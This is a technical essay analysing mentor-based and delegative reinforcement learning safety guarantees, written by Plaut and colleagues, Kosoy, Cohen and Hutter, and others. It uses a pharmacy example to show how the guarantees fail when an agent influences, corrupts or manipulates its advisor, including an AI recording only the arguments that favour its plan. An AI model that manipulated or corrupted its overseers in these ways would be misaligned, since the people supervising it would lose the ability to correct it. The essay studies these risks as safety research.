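|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | May depend on the whole history | May depend on the whole history | Depends on the last state and action, by a fixed rule |
| Payoff | Known penalty for a wrong answer | Unknown; may change at every step and react to the agent | Unknown but fixed function of state and action |
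| Correct answer | May depend on the whole history, including queries | Fixed by state | Fixed by state |

It may look odd that the payoffs can react to the agent while the mentor can't, because in ordinary learning a shifting payoff is the main difficulty. But this agent ignores payoffs, so they can't mislead it. The world may even turn against the mentor. Suppose the program's earlier prescriptions have made a bacterium resistant, so that the pharmacist's usual antibiotic no longer works. The theorem still holds, because the agent is compared with a pharmacist who would go on prescribing the same antibiotic. (The payoffs must satisfy local generalization at every step, so they aren't entirely free.)

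The mentor's answers are the agent's only evidence. In their conference slides, Plaut, Zhu and Russell listed the next problems as maximizing reward, managing without a mentor, and applications. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add more realistic detection of unfamiliar states, partly hidden states, and an unknown class of rules. Neither list includes a mentor who changes.

One step of the proof uses the fixed rule but needs only a weaker assumption. The default learner's guarantee covers a run in which it carries out its own proposals, but the real agent sometimes takes the mentor's action instead, and the world reacts to what the agent did. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore show how to reconstruct the real history from the learner's proposals and the mentor's rule. The same reconstruction would work one step at a time if the mentor's answer were instead a fixed, deterministic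 function of the whole history, because the history so far determines the next answer, which determines the agent's action, which extends the history. The space argument for counting queries also holds however the mentor changes, because it compares each new proposal only with answers as the mentor gave them at the time.

### The agent makes few mistakes only if one rule fits every answer

The count of mistakes relies on realizability, the assumption that the learner's class of rules contains the mentor's own rule. A learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best rule in the class would have made. Under realizability, the best rule makes none, so the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. Realizability also reduces the regret from the usual order √*k* to order log *k*.

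Both advantages can disappear if the mentor reacts to the agent. A pharmacist might then answer the same chart differently in January and June, and no rule that assigns one answer to each chart can match both responses.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues remark that the usual square-root bounds would be too weak for their final theorem, but they don't show the calculation. It turns out to leave one exception. Write *k* = *T*^*a* and ε = *T*^(−*b*). With regret √*k* on the checked steps, the learner's regret over the whole run is of order

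(*T*/*k*) · √*k* = *T*/√*k* = *T*^(1−*a*/2).

If the best rule fitted every answer, this would also be the number of mistakes. Multiplying by ε gives a safety shortfall of order *T*^(1−*a*/2−*b*), which goes to zero only if

*b* > 1 − *a*/2.

The number of random checks is sublinear only if *a* < 1. The right side is then more than ½, so *b* must be too. But covering *n*-dimensional space with stored answers takes on the order of *T*^(*nb*) queries, which is sublinear only if *b* < 1/*n*. Both conditions on *b* can hold only if *n* = 1.

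So with the square-root bound, this proof gives a vanishing shortfall and sublinear queries only if a single number describes the state. With *a* = *b* = 4/5, for example, the shortfall is of order *T*^(−1/5) and the number of queries is of order *T*^(4/5). With two numbers, no *b* works, because it would have to be both above and below ½. This is a limit of the method of proof, and another algorithm might do better.

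Even the exception helps little if the mentor changes, because it counts only the learner's mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule. Suppose the pharmacist gives one answer to a certain kind of chart for the first half of the run and the opposite answer for the second half. If all charts are of this kind, every fixed rule is wrong about half the time, so the number of mistakes the best one makes, *B*, is about *T*/2. The safety bound becomes *L* · ε · (*T*/√*k* + *B*). With ε = *T*^(−4/5), the second term is about *L* · *T*^(1/5)/2, which grows with the length of the run.

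How large can *B* be before the guarantee fails? The proof by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues already contains most of an answer, although they use it only for mentors who never change. For a finite class of *N* rules and any adversary, they quote a bound that limits the number of mistakes to about 1.58 · (*B* + ln *N*). This is better than the square-root bound when *B* is small. If the learner sees only the randomly checked answers, the same sampling argument as before gives about

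1.58 · (*B* + (*T*/*k*) · ln *N*).

With the paper's choice of ε, the shortfall still goes to zero if *B* grows more slowly than *T*^(1/(*n*+1)). Over a million steps, this threshold is about 1,000 steps when *n* is 1, 100 when *n* is 2, and three or four when *n* is 10. The proof therefore still works if the mentor occasionally departs from an otherwise fixed rule, but not if the departures happen at a constant rate, however low. This extension also assumes that a mistake in a familiar state still causes a loss of at most *L*ε, which is doubtful if the mentor has changed.

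### Stored answers can go out of date

In a familiar state, the agent takes an action that the mentor once chose in a nearby state. The proof compares this action with the one the mentor would choose in the present state. If the mentor is fixed, the two actions can differ only because the states differ.

With a changing mentor, they can also differ because of the time that has passed. Let πᵤ be the mentor's rule at step *u*, when the agent stored the answer for state *s*′, and πₜ the rule now, at step *t*. The papers have no need to separate these effects, but adding and subtracting one term does it:

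μₜ(*s*, πₜ(*s*)) − μₜ(*s*, πᵤ(*s*′)) = [μₜ(*s*, πₜ(*s*)) − μₜ(*s*, πₜ(*s*′))] + [μₜ(*s*, πₜ(*s*′)) − μₜ(*s*, πᵤ(*s*′))].

The first bracket is the loss from using an answer from a slightly different state. If the mentor's current rule satisfies local generalization, this loss is at most *L*ε. The second bracket is the difference made by the mentor's change of mind about *s*′, which the assumptions don't limit. It can be large even if *s* and *s*′ are the same state, so reducing ε doesn't help.

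Its sign depends on whether the mentor has improved or got worse.

Suppose first that the mentor has improved because of something the agent did. The program has a near miss with a drug, and the pharmacist learns from it and would now advise a lower dose. The bracket is positive, because the stored advice is more dangerous than the advice the pharmacist would give today. But the charts look familiar, so the program follows the old advice without asking.

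The random checks don't correct this quickly. In the complete version of the algorithm that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues write out for two actions, each rule has a weight that shrinks by a factor of e whenever the rule disagrees with a checked answer. Suppose the only two rules are the old dose and the new dose, and the near miss comes halfway through a run of a million steps. With *n* = 1 there are about 32,000 checks in all, and about 16,000 of them support the old dose before the pharmacist changes. It then takes about 16,000 checks supporting the new dose for the two weights to become equal, which uses up the rest of the run. The program therefore gives the old dose for nearly half a million steps after the pharmacist has stopped recommending it. Even if the old dose adds a risk of only 1 in 100,000 each time, the chance of getting through those steps safely is about e⁻⁵, or less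 than 1 per cent.

Now suppose the pharmacist has become worse, perhaps after months of trouble-free suggestions, and would approve a dose that they used to correct. The same slowness now protects the patients, because the program keeps giving the careful dose that the pharmacist taught it earlier. The second bracket is negative, and so is the program's regret against the pharmacist's present answers, which means the program does better than its mentor would now. In this respect it is safer than the agent in the careful/shortcut example, which copied the mentor again at every step.

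This protection covers only states where the agent has a good stored answer. In an unfamiliar state, it asks the worsened mentor, follows the answer and stores it. The later in the run the mentor gets worse, the more good answers the agent will already have stored.

A mix of old and new answers can also disable the familiarity check. With a fixed mentor, neighbouring states can have different stored answers only near a boundary of the mentor's rule, where local generalization ensures that both answers are almost equally good. After the mentor changes, they can differ anywhere. Once the random checks have led the default learner to propose the new action, the agent finds no stored example of it nearby, asks, and stores the mentor's new answer next to the old one. Both actions then count as familiar in that area, so the agent will take whichever one the default learner proposes without asking,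 even if one of them is dangerous.

The agent never deletes a stored answer. Emptying the store would remove stale answers, but the agent would first have to notice that the mentor had changed, and it would also lose the answers that were still good.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell have another algorithm, for cases where a single number describes each state and the mentor's rule switches action only a limited number of times along the range. It can learn cutoff rules even when the adversary picks each state exactly. The algorithm divides the range into short intervals, asks once in each and reuses the answer throughout the interval. After a set number of uses, it splits the interval in two and asks again in the half that contains no earlier query, while the other half keeps the old answer. Splitting therefore replaces some stale advice, but only in intervals the agent visits often, and never right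 around the original query.

### The reward theorem compares two separate runs

The safety bound limits regret along the agent's own path, so an agent that corrupted its mentor and then copied the bad advice could still satisfy it. The reward theorem by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead limits policy regret, which compares the agent with a separate run by the mentor and so can include the damage done by a corrupted mentor. The proof that policy regret stays small therefore needs a mentor the agent can't corrupt.

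The argument tracks how far apart the two runs can drift. Let δₜ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that the mentor's run is in the set at step *t* and the probability that the agent's run is. Both runs start in the same place, so δ₁ is 0. Let αₜ measure how differently the agent and the mentor would affect the next state if both acted in the agent's present situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that

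δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + αₜ.

The safety bound limits the sum of all the αₜ to *R*, so the runs never drift further apart than *R*.

The inequality holds because applying one rule to two similar distributions of states can't make them less similar. If a patient has nearly the same chance of being in each condition in both runs, and the same pharmacist then treats the patient, the chances will still be nearly the same afterwards. This requires the pharmacist in the agent's run to treat each condition exactly as the pharmacist acting alone would.

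If the agent can influence the mentor, these are in effect two different pharmacists. Suppose for simplicity that a mentor left alone follows a rule fixed by state, and that only the agent's behavior can change it. Repeating the argument then produces an extra term:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + αₜ + βₜ.

Here βₜ measures how differently the influenced and uninfluenced mentors would affect the next state, given the agent's current state. The papers have no such term because it is always zero with a fixed mentor, and nothing else in the proof limits it. An agent that copies the influenced mentor perfectly has αₜ = 0 at every step. But if this gives it a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into a trap that the original mentor would avoid, its chance of falling in within 100 steps is 63 percentage points higher than the original mentor's.

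The same problem arises with rewards, even if no state of the world is worse. The proof bounds state-based regret by scoring the states in both runs with the same function *r*(*s*, π(*s*)), but an influenced mentor may handle the same state worse in the agent's run. One could restore a single function by including the mentor's condition in the state, but the theorem's assumptions would then have to hold for the enlarged state.

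The mentor's separate run also becomes less clear when the mentor reacts to the agent. A rule fixed by state determines everything the mentor would do alone, but for a mentor who reacts, someone has to specify how the mentor would behave without an agent, and a record of the mentor's answers to the agent may not contain that information. For example, the mentor could be a pharmacist who gets tired. In the agent's run with *n* = 1, the pharmacist answers on the order of 32,000 questions. In the separate run, the same pharmacist would have to choose a million doses without help, and exhaustion might make them do worse than the agent does with stored advice. The agent's regret would then be low or even negative, because the comparison is with an overworked mentor.

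## What must the advisor be like in delegative reinforcement learning?

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, not with the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. An exhausted advisor therefore doesn't lower the standard the agent is judged against. But the agent still relies on the advisor to learn which actions are safe, and it treats every answer as evidence about the world. This means an advisor whose habits have shifted can mislead the agent even if none of the advice is bad.

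### What the theorem assumes and promises

The world has finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward in each state, but not how actions lead from one state to another. It starts with *N* equally probable hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis pairs a rule for how the world responds to actions with a rule υ(*a* | *s*) for how likely the advisor is to take action *a* in state *s*.

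Kosoy calls an advisor "ε-sane" if two things hold in every state:

- every action the advisor might take is safe in the long run;
- the advisor takes some action that is optimal for long-term planning with probability greater than ε.

A sane pharmacist may often waste a day on a weak drug but never does permanent harm. If ε = 0.05, the pharmacist only has to choose the best treatment slightly more than one time in 20.

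Every hypothesis must describe an advisor who is sane in the world that hypothesis describes. So if a hypothesis is true, any action it gives the advisor some chance of taking is safe, and the algorithm relies on this inference.

1. At the start of each block of steps, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and adopts the optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent acts alone. Otherwise it delegates: the advisor chooses and carries out an action while the agent watches.
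3. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any choice the advisor made.
4. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the advisor when no action passes.

Discarding improbable hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make it delegate the same decision forever. But the agent might discard the true hypothesis, and Kosoy proves a limit on this risk. With *N* hypotheses, the agent can discard on at most *N* − 1 occasions, and on each occasion the probability that the true hypothesis is below the threshold is at most η. The total risk is therefore at most η(*N* − 1), or 9 per cent with ten hypotheses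 and η = 0.01.

A similar argument limits the number of delegations. The agent delegates only when its surviving hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each answer should reduce its uncertainty by at least a certain amount. It starts with finite uncertainty, ln *N*, so it can't delegate indefinitely. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 6,000 delegations on average, however long the run.

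For a planning horizon of *H* steps, Kosoy lowers η in proportion to *H*^(−1/4) and lengthens the blocks in proportion to *H*^(1/4). Regret is then of order *H*^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order *H*^(1/4). At a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, regret is about 32,000 and the number of delegations is about 32.

The constants are not small. The regret bound includes the factor

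(*N*⁶ · ln *N* · (1/ε + *A*) · (*t* + 1))^(1/4),

where *A* is the number of actions and *t* measures the cost of recoverable mistakes. With *N* = 10, ε = 0.1, *A* = 2 and *t* = 1, this factor is about 86. The bound for a million steps is then about 2.7 million, which is more than all the reward there is to lose. Even if the theorem's remaining, unspecified constant is 1, the bound says nothing until the horizon exceeds about 55 million steps.

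### A sane advisor can still lead the agent into a trap

Suppose the program treats a chronic illness with one of three drugs. Drugs *a* and *b* keep patients stable equally well. Drug *c* is in fact fatal, and the pharmacist never chooses it. Under a rival hypothesis, *c* is a cure that the pharmacist occasionally uses.

| Drug | Chance that the pharmacist chooses it, by the true hypothesis | Chance by the rival hypothesis |
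|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| *b* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| *c* | 0 | 0.01 |

Both hypotheses describe a sane pharmacist if ε is below 0.01. Whenever the program follows the rival hypothesis, it proposes *c*. The true hypothesis rules *c* out, so the program delegates. An unchanged pharmacist would choose *b* in about two of 20 delegations, and the program would soon discard the rival hypothesis.

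But suppose that the program has often prescribed *b* when acting alone, and the pharmacist has picked up the habit. In 20 delegations the pharmacist now chooses *b* ten times and *a* ten times. The probability of these answers under the true hypothesis, divided by their probability under the rival, is

(0.10/0.50)¹⁰ · (0.90/0.49)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

With η = 0.01, the program wouldn't need all 20 answers to discard the true hypothesis. If the answers alternate, starting with *b*, it does so at the seventh. Only the rival hypothesis then remains, so *c* passes the safety check and the program prescribes it without asking.

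The pharmacist has been sane throughout, since both *a* and *b* are safe and optimal. But the agent also needs the advisor to make choices with the *frequencies* that the true hypothesis predicts. This kind of error is negligible in the proof when the advisor is fixed, because the probability that an unchanged pharmacist would choose *b* ten or more times in 20 is only about 7 in a million. Once the pharmacist has changed, the limit of η(*N* − 1) no longer applies, because the answers don't come from any of the *N* rules.

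Lowering η to one in a million only postpones the error from the 7th delegation to the 27th. A smaller change in the pharmacist can also cause the error. If the chance of *b* rises from 10 to just 27 per cent, the evidence on average favors neither hypothesis, and the program is about as likely to discard the true hypothesis as its rival.

Influence can also make an advisor insane, which makes delegation itself dangerous. If each delegated choice carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal dose, 32 delegations carry a risk of about 28 per cent. A lapse that happens to do no harm may be worse in the long run. The true hypothesis gave zero probability to the advisor taking the unsafe action, so a single lapse rules that hypothesis out. The agent may then conclude that the action is safe and repeat it without delegating.

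If every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor's choice a probability of zero, Bayes' rule requires division by zero. Kosoy lets the agent do anything then, such as reset all hypotheses to equal probability, because this can't happen while the true hypothesis survives. With an influenced advisor, it can happen before the agent has discarded any hypothesis. Resetting the probabilities would bring back the true hypothesis, but the agent could discard it again on the same kind of evidence.

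### Advisors who react, and advisors who become corrupt

The 2019 theorem is narrower in one respect than its predecessor in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), which lets the advisor's choices depend on the history and not only on the current state. The pharmacist's new habit is then not a problem, provided that the true hypothesis includes it. That hypothesis would predict more choices of *b* after the program had prescribed *b* many times, so the 20 answers would no longer count against it. But someone must have included the pharmacist's actual reaction in the list of hypotheses. The list can be countably infinite, but the guarantee then comes without a rate.

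The same post requires the advisor to be sane only in uncorrupt states; in corrupt states, both the advisor and the reward signal may be unreliable. In uncorrupt states, the advisor's own actions must also never lead to a corrupt state, and some nearly optimal action must be certain to avoid one. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single inescapable state that has zero reward. Corrupting the advisor then becomes a trap like any other, and an agent that takes only actions the advisor might take will avoid it. The regret rate is unchanged.

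The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported Kosoy's work. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) says that the published article omitted this result for lack of space. It also says that, under certain assumptions, the agent's advice channel will never be tampered with. But the theorem itself leaves a small probability of failure, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis.

Those assumptions fit sudden corruption, such as bribery or sabotage, better than gradual complacency. Suppose the pharmacist stops checking carefully after the agent gives a hundred doses without incident. The pharmacist would have given the same doses, and the state depends only on the actions and observations, not on who chose the actions. So the pharmacist's own actions would also lead to the corrupt state, which the conditions forbid. For the same reason, the model can't represent a pharmacist losing skill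 through lack of practice.

Kosoy called the requirements "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", since they assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. One step of the proof removes every state that the agent can't reach from its starting point. In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen said he suspected that this limits the result to ergodic worlds, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That seems mistaken, because the step keeps both Heaven and Hell, which the agent can reach from the start but can't return from.

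### How reluctant must the advisor be to become corrupt?

Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deals with agents that can't see their rewards and must infer them from the advisor's actions. The advisor must meet a stricter condition here, in that its probability of taking an action must fall exponentially with the long-term value the action loses. The rate of this exponential fall must grow faster than *t*^(2/3), where *t* is the planning horizon.

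A commenter named Tom objected that such an advisor still has some chance of entering a trap, so regret should grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that the theorem assumes a different advisor policy for each horizon, and that this chance goes to zero as the horizon grows. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, for example, an advisor whose strength is exactly *t*^(2/3) would choose a ruinous action with probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, but would choose a useful action only about 11 per cent more often than a harmless but useless one. The reply answers the mathematical objection, but a real pharmacist won't become more careful just because a designer gives the program a longer horizon.

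This post treats corruption as an event, such as manipulation of the operator, that the agent can avoid for a long time while keeping most of the attainable value. The advisor must be as averse to this event as if the agent would take the worst possible actions forever afterward. Kosoy thought this requirement "much too strong" in general, because by the time corruption occurs the agent might have learned enough to detect it and carry on alone. Another commenter, Alex, thought the definition of an avoidable event was too weak. Alex read it as counting being hit in the face with a brick in round 2 as avoidable even if it always happened, as long as it did no lasting harm.

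*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (Kosoy, 2017) does not use the concept of avoidable events. The advisor may behave in any way in a corrupt state, provided that reaching that state requires an action the advisor would never take. The formalism also allows partial corruption, where the advisor in a corrupt state underrates the loss from an action by up to δ at each step. If corruption happens early in the run, the guarantee still holds as long as the advisor overrated the losses on the way to corruption by a total of about δ*t* or more.

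This condition is demanding even for small errors. With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, δ*t* is 1, which is the whole value at stake on Kosoy's scale. If a series of routine approvals would make a pharmacist slightly but permanently careless, the pharmacist would have to be as reluctant to give those approvals as to lose everything. People usually become careless gradually, because no single step seems to matter.

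### Advisors who sometimes fail

A sane advisor can't help with an emergency it couldn't handle alone. If every hour of delay risks disaster, any choice but the best loses long-term value and so counts as insane. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (Kosoy, 2017) therefore separates safe states from dangerous ones, in which a catastrophe is impending. In a dangerous state, the advisor may do anything with probability δ per step, even something that leads to corruption.

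If danger lasts τ steps on average under a good policy, the agent's regret, as a fraction of the total value, is of order δ · τ^(1/4) · *H*^(3/4) in the cases of most interest. In Kosoy's example, the danger ends only when someone enters a secret string of *n* binary digits. The advisor can recognize the complete string but otherwise types and deletes at random, so it would need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to enter the string itself. For *n* = 30 that is about a billion steps, and at a risk of 1 in 24 million per step (*n*⁻⁵) the advisor would almost certainly suffer a catastrophe. The agent has a finite list of candidate strings, so it can enter one and let the advisor judge it. The agent's risk of catastrophe goes to zero as *n* grows, though only at a rate of about *n*^(−1/4).

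The theory allows the advisor to fail occasionally, but only while the danger lasts. In safe states, the advisor must again avoid all lasting harm. If ordinary contact with the agent slowly erodes the advisor's judgment, the advisor never reaches a state where the erosion stops, so τ has no finite value and the bound doesn't apply.

In later exchanges with other researchers, Kosoy accepted that an advisor who acts sensibly alone might not when taking over from an AI. If the AI has half-built a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may have no safe next move. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. The AI would then have to write explanations of the kind the advisor could have written. Kosoy didn't think this was enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could record every argument for a plan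 and none against it.

A later proposal by Kosoy counts manipulation of the user as failure at the task. The AI can limit this risk by choosing only among the best fraction φ of the things the user might have done. If the user working alone would become corrupt with probability ε, the AI's choices can raise this to at most ε/φ. For example, a risk of 1 in 10,000 could become 1 in 100 if the AI picks from the best 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the AI has a good model of how the user would behave, but the AI's own influence could make that model out of date.

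*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes another protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which is still hypothetical. It is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. If the AI can change those values, the designers also have to decide whether it should learn the values from before or after the change.

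## What is a pessimistic agent's performance guarantee worth if its mentor reacts to it?

Kosoy's 2019 theorem can fail if an advisor merely picks up a new habit. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem holds under much larger changes, because it requires only that the mentor's behavior be a fixed function of history. But the mentor sets the standard the agent has to meet, and a pharmacist acting as mentor may set a lower one after becoming bored or overconfident.

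### How the agent acts and when it asks

The agent begins with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the history and the latest action. The agent assigns every model a prior probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses its actions as follows.

1. It takes the most probable world-models in order until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 per cent.
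2. It works out the value of every policy in each of these models. The value is the expected future reward from the current history onwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less.
3. It follows the policy whose lowest value among these models is highest. This is the agent's *pessimistic value*.

If a model with a probability of 10 per cent predicts that an untried drug is fatal, an agent with β = 0.95 can't leave that model out, because the others add up to only 90 per cent. It therefore prefers a drug it knows, even if most of its models predict that the new one is better.

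Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it relies on the mentor for new ideas. It keeps a second list, of mentor-models, which are possible rules for how the mentor chooses actions given the history. It updates their probabilities only on the steps where the mentor acted. At every step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value of letting that mentor take over permanently in that world. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the real mentor chooses the action. For example, if the drawn value is 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.6 and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with 10 per cent probability. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is zero.

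Let *V*(agent, *h*) be the true value of following the pessimistic policy from history *h* onwards, and *V*(mentor, *h*) the true value if the mentor takes over at *h*. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf ( *V*(agent, *h*ₜ) − *V*(mentor, *h*ₜ) ) ≥ 0.

For any margin, however small, the agent eventually stops falling short of the mentor by more than that margin. The probability that it asks for help also provably goes to zero. Both results assume that the agent assigns positive prior probability to the true world and to the mentor's true rule, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Neither result gives a rate of convergence.

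### Where the proof uses the mentor's rule

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's value is ahead of the agent's by some fixed amount, 7ε, at infinitely many steps.

The agent's probabilities for the true world-model and the true mentor-model can't approach zero. The reciprocal of each probability is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. A martingale that is never negative converges to a finite number with probability 1, whereas the reciprocal would grow without bound if the probability approached zero. This argument requires all of the mentor's answers to come from one rule that was on the agent's list of models from the start. If they don't, the probability of every mentor-model that resembles the mentor may approach zero.

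Since both true models keep some probability, the agent continues to draw them together, which may lead it to query the mentor whenever the mentor would do much better than the agent. The mentor therefore takes over for any given number of consecutive steps infinitely often, and the agent's predictions about these stretches become accurate. Here the proof also requires every mentor-model that keeps some probability to agree with the real mentor wherever the agent keeps asking. Otherwise the agent might ask repeatedly, hoping to see a treatment that the real mentor never gives.

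The agent could now copy the mentor for *k* steps and then return to its own policy. Copying can't clearly improve on that policy, which already has the best pessimistic value, so the mentor's advantage must lie more than *k* steps ahead. This argument requires the mentor's rule to be a function of the history, because the agent can't copy choices that depend on something it doesn't know.

The same argument works for every *k*, but rewards in the distant future count for little. If each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before and ε is 0.01, a lead of 0.07 becomes impossible once the advantage has to lie about 350 steps ahead, which gives the contradiction. Queries become rare because no pair of models that keeps its probability still predicts a value clearly above the pessimistic one.

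These steps need only a single rule, however complex, that takes account of the mentor's reactions, so the mentor does not have to give the same answer twice.

### The gap can close because the mentor gets worse

Suppose the usual treatment on a ward earns 0.6 a day and a newer one would earn 0.9. A pharmacist working alone would have a few trivial mishaps in the first 30 days, review the treatments because of them, and switch to the newer one on day 31. The program happens to use the usual treatment for a month without a mishap, so nothing in the record prompts the pharmacist to review the treatments, and the pharmacist never does.

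With the same 1 per cent discount per step, the value of letting the pharmacist take over on day 1 is about 0.82, and the program's value is 0.6. On day 31 both are 0.6, so the gap has closed, as the theorem requires, although the program has learned nothing. By day 1,000 the program has earned about 290 less than the pharmacist would have earned alone. It is also unlikely to discover the newer treatment, because a pessimistic agent avoids untried drugs.

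This comparison is somewhat stricter than regret along the agent's own path, which replaces one action at a time. Here the mentor takes over permanently, so the comparison still counts mistakes that the agent is about to make and the mentor would avoid. But the guarantee concerns only the limit, and a shortfall that disappears after 30 days does not affect it.

The result would be different if the pharmacist had switched treatments first and become careless later. The program would already have seen the newer treatment work, and because it maximizes reward instead of imitating, it would have no reason to follow the pharmacist back to the old one. The agent in the careful/shortcut example lacked this protection because it copied its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove a modest version of this advantage for a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which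 earns ½. In the long run, the pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time.

The agent's influence therefore does most harm to whatever the mentor has not yet taught it. That makes early influence especially costly.

### Should an agent's earlier mistakes count against it?

Plaut and colleagues, in their paper on earning reward, criticize guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, for "defining regret relative to prior errors". They object that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They had damage to the world in mind, but the objection applies equally to damage to the mentor. Their own theorem limits policy regret, which counts both kinds of damage, but the theorem holds only if the agent can't influence the mentor.

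Cohen and colleagues give a serious defence of the weaker standard. Low regret requires an agent to do as well as was possible from the beginning, whereas asymptotic optimality requires only that it eventually do as well as is possible from where it is. They had proved that even asymptotic optimality leads to the agent's destruction or incapacitation in sufficiently difficult environments. Matching a mentor from the current history onwards was the strongest guarantee they knew of that avoids this in computable environments generally. They invited others to find a guarantee in between.

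The earlier example of a mentor with one secret sensitive step supports them. The history fully determines what that mentor does, yet no agent that rarely asks can keep its policy regret low, so nobody can extend Cohen and Hutter's theorem to policy regret without further assumptions about the mentor. This explains why the theorem is weak, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether a program has made its pharmacist worse.

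### Reactions that leave no trace in the record

Cohen and Hutter's formal history does not record who chose each action, so neither a mentor-model nor a world-model can depend on that information. If the mentor reacts to who chose an action, the performance guarantee can fail.

Suppose again that the usual treatment earns 0.6. The agent has two equally probable world-models. In the true one, the newer treatment earns 0.9, and in the other it earns nothing. A pharmacist who is called in chooses the usual treatment on the first day, to be safe. If left in charge for a second consecutive day, the pharmacist knows the case better, switches to the newer treatment and stays with it. The previous day's record shows the usual treatment and a reward of 0.6 whether the agent or the pharmacist was in charge, so no rule that maps records to answers can describe this pharmacist.

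Suppose the agent has two equally probable mentor-models. One always gives the usual treatment. The other, the hopeful one, gives it on the first day of the run and the newer treatment on every later day. With the margin described above, the agent asks only when it draws both the hopeful mentor-model and the hopeful world-model, which happens on about 4 per cent of days. Its first call will almost certainly follow a day when the program was in charge, so the pharmacist will give the usual treatment. That rules out the hopeful mentor-model, and the agent never asks again. It earns 0.6 a day forever, while the pharmacist in charge would earn 0.9 a day from the second day on. The agent avoids this only if it asks on both of the first two days, and the chance of that is about 1 in 700.

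Recording in the history who chose each action would solve the problem in this example. The pharmacist's real rule could then be one of the mentor-models, and a cautious answer to a single call would not be evidence against it. The agent would keep asking on about 4 per cent of days. After about 750 days on average, two calls would fall on consecutive days, and the pharmacist would show the agent the newer treatment.

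Cohen and colleagues already use a history of this kind for Mentee, the agent in their earlier work. Mentee maximizes expected reward over all its world-models instead of assuming the worst. It asks the mentor to act for a while when it expects to learn a lot about the world or the mentor by doing so. As in Kosoy's proof, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of asking goes to zero. Its value from the current history onwards comes to at least match the mentor's, as the pessimistic agent's does.

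An approximation of Mentee also ran in a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it handed about 7 per cent of its steps to the mentor. But the experiment didn't test the part of the theorem that allows for a mentor's reactions, because each mentor-model chose moves based only on the current square.

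Recording who acted isn't always enough. If nurses follow the pharmacist's instructions more carefully than the program's, the program can't reproduce the pharmacist's results by copying the doses, and the copying step of the proof fails. That step also fails if the mentor knows something the program can't observe, as when a pharmacist avoids a drug because of an allergy reported by telephone.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, makes a similar point about training data. The analysis assumes that whoever generated the data chose actions using only the recorded history, which may not hold if the demonstrator had additional information. The pharmacist's choice of drug would then be a clue to the allergy, but these agents treat only observations and rewards as evidence about the world, not actions.

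The harm from a wrong model of the mentor depends on the kind of error. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that assumes its expert always acts optimally. If the expert occasionally picks a worse action, the learner still reaches the truth, but more slowly. A deceptive expert can steer the learner towards false beliefs. The pharmacist in the example is honest and makes no mistakes, but the agent still draws the wrong conclusion because its record omits the fact that explains the pharmacist's answers.

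### Several mentors who take over at random

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, doesn't need to model the mentor. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward over a mixture of world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose, so it is cautious without a separate worst-case rule.

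The agent hands control to a mentor in two situations. If the best value it can expect is −1 or lower, any available mentor takes the next step. At other times, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, it starts a *rollout*, in which a mentor takes over for

ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps,

where γ is the discount factor. It selects the mentor at random, and each mentor *i* has a preset probability *p*ᵢ of being selected.

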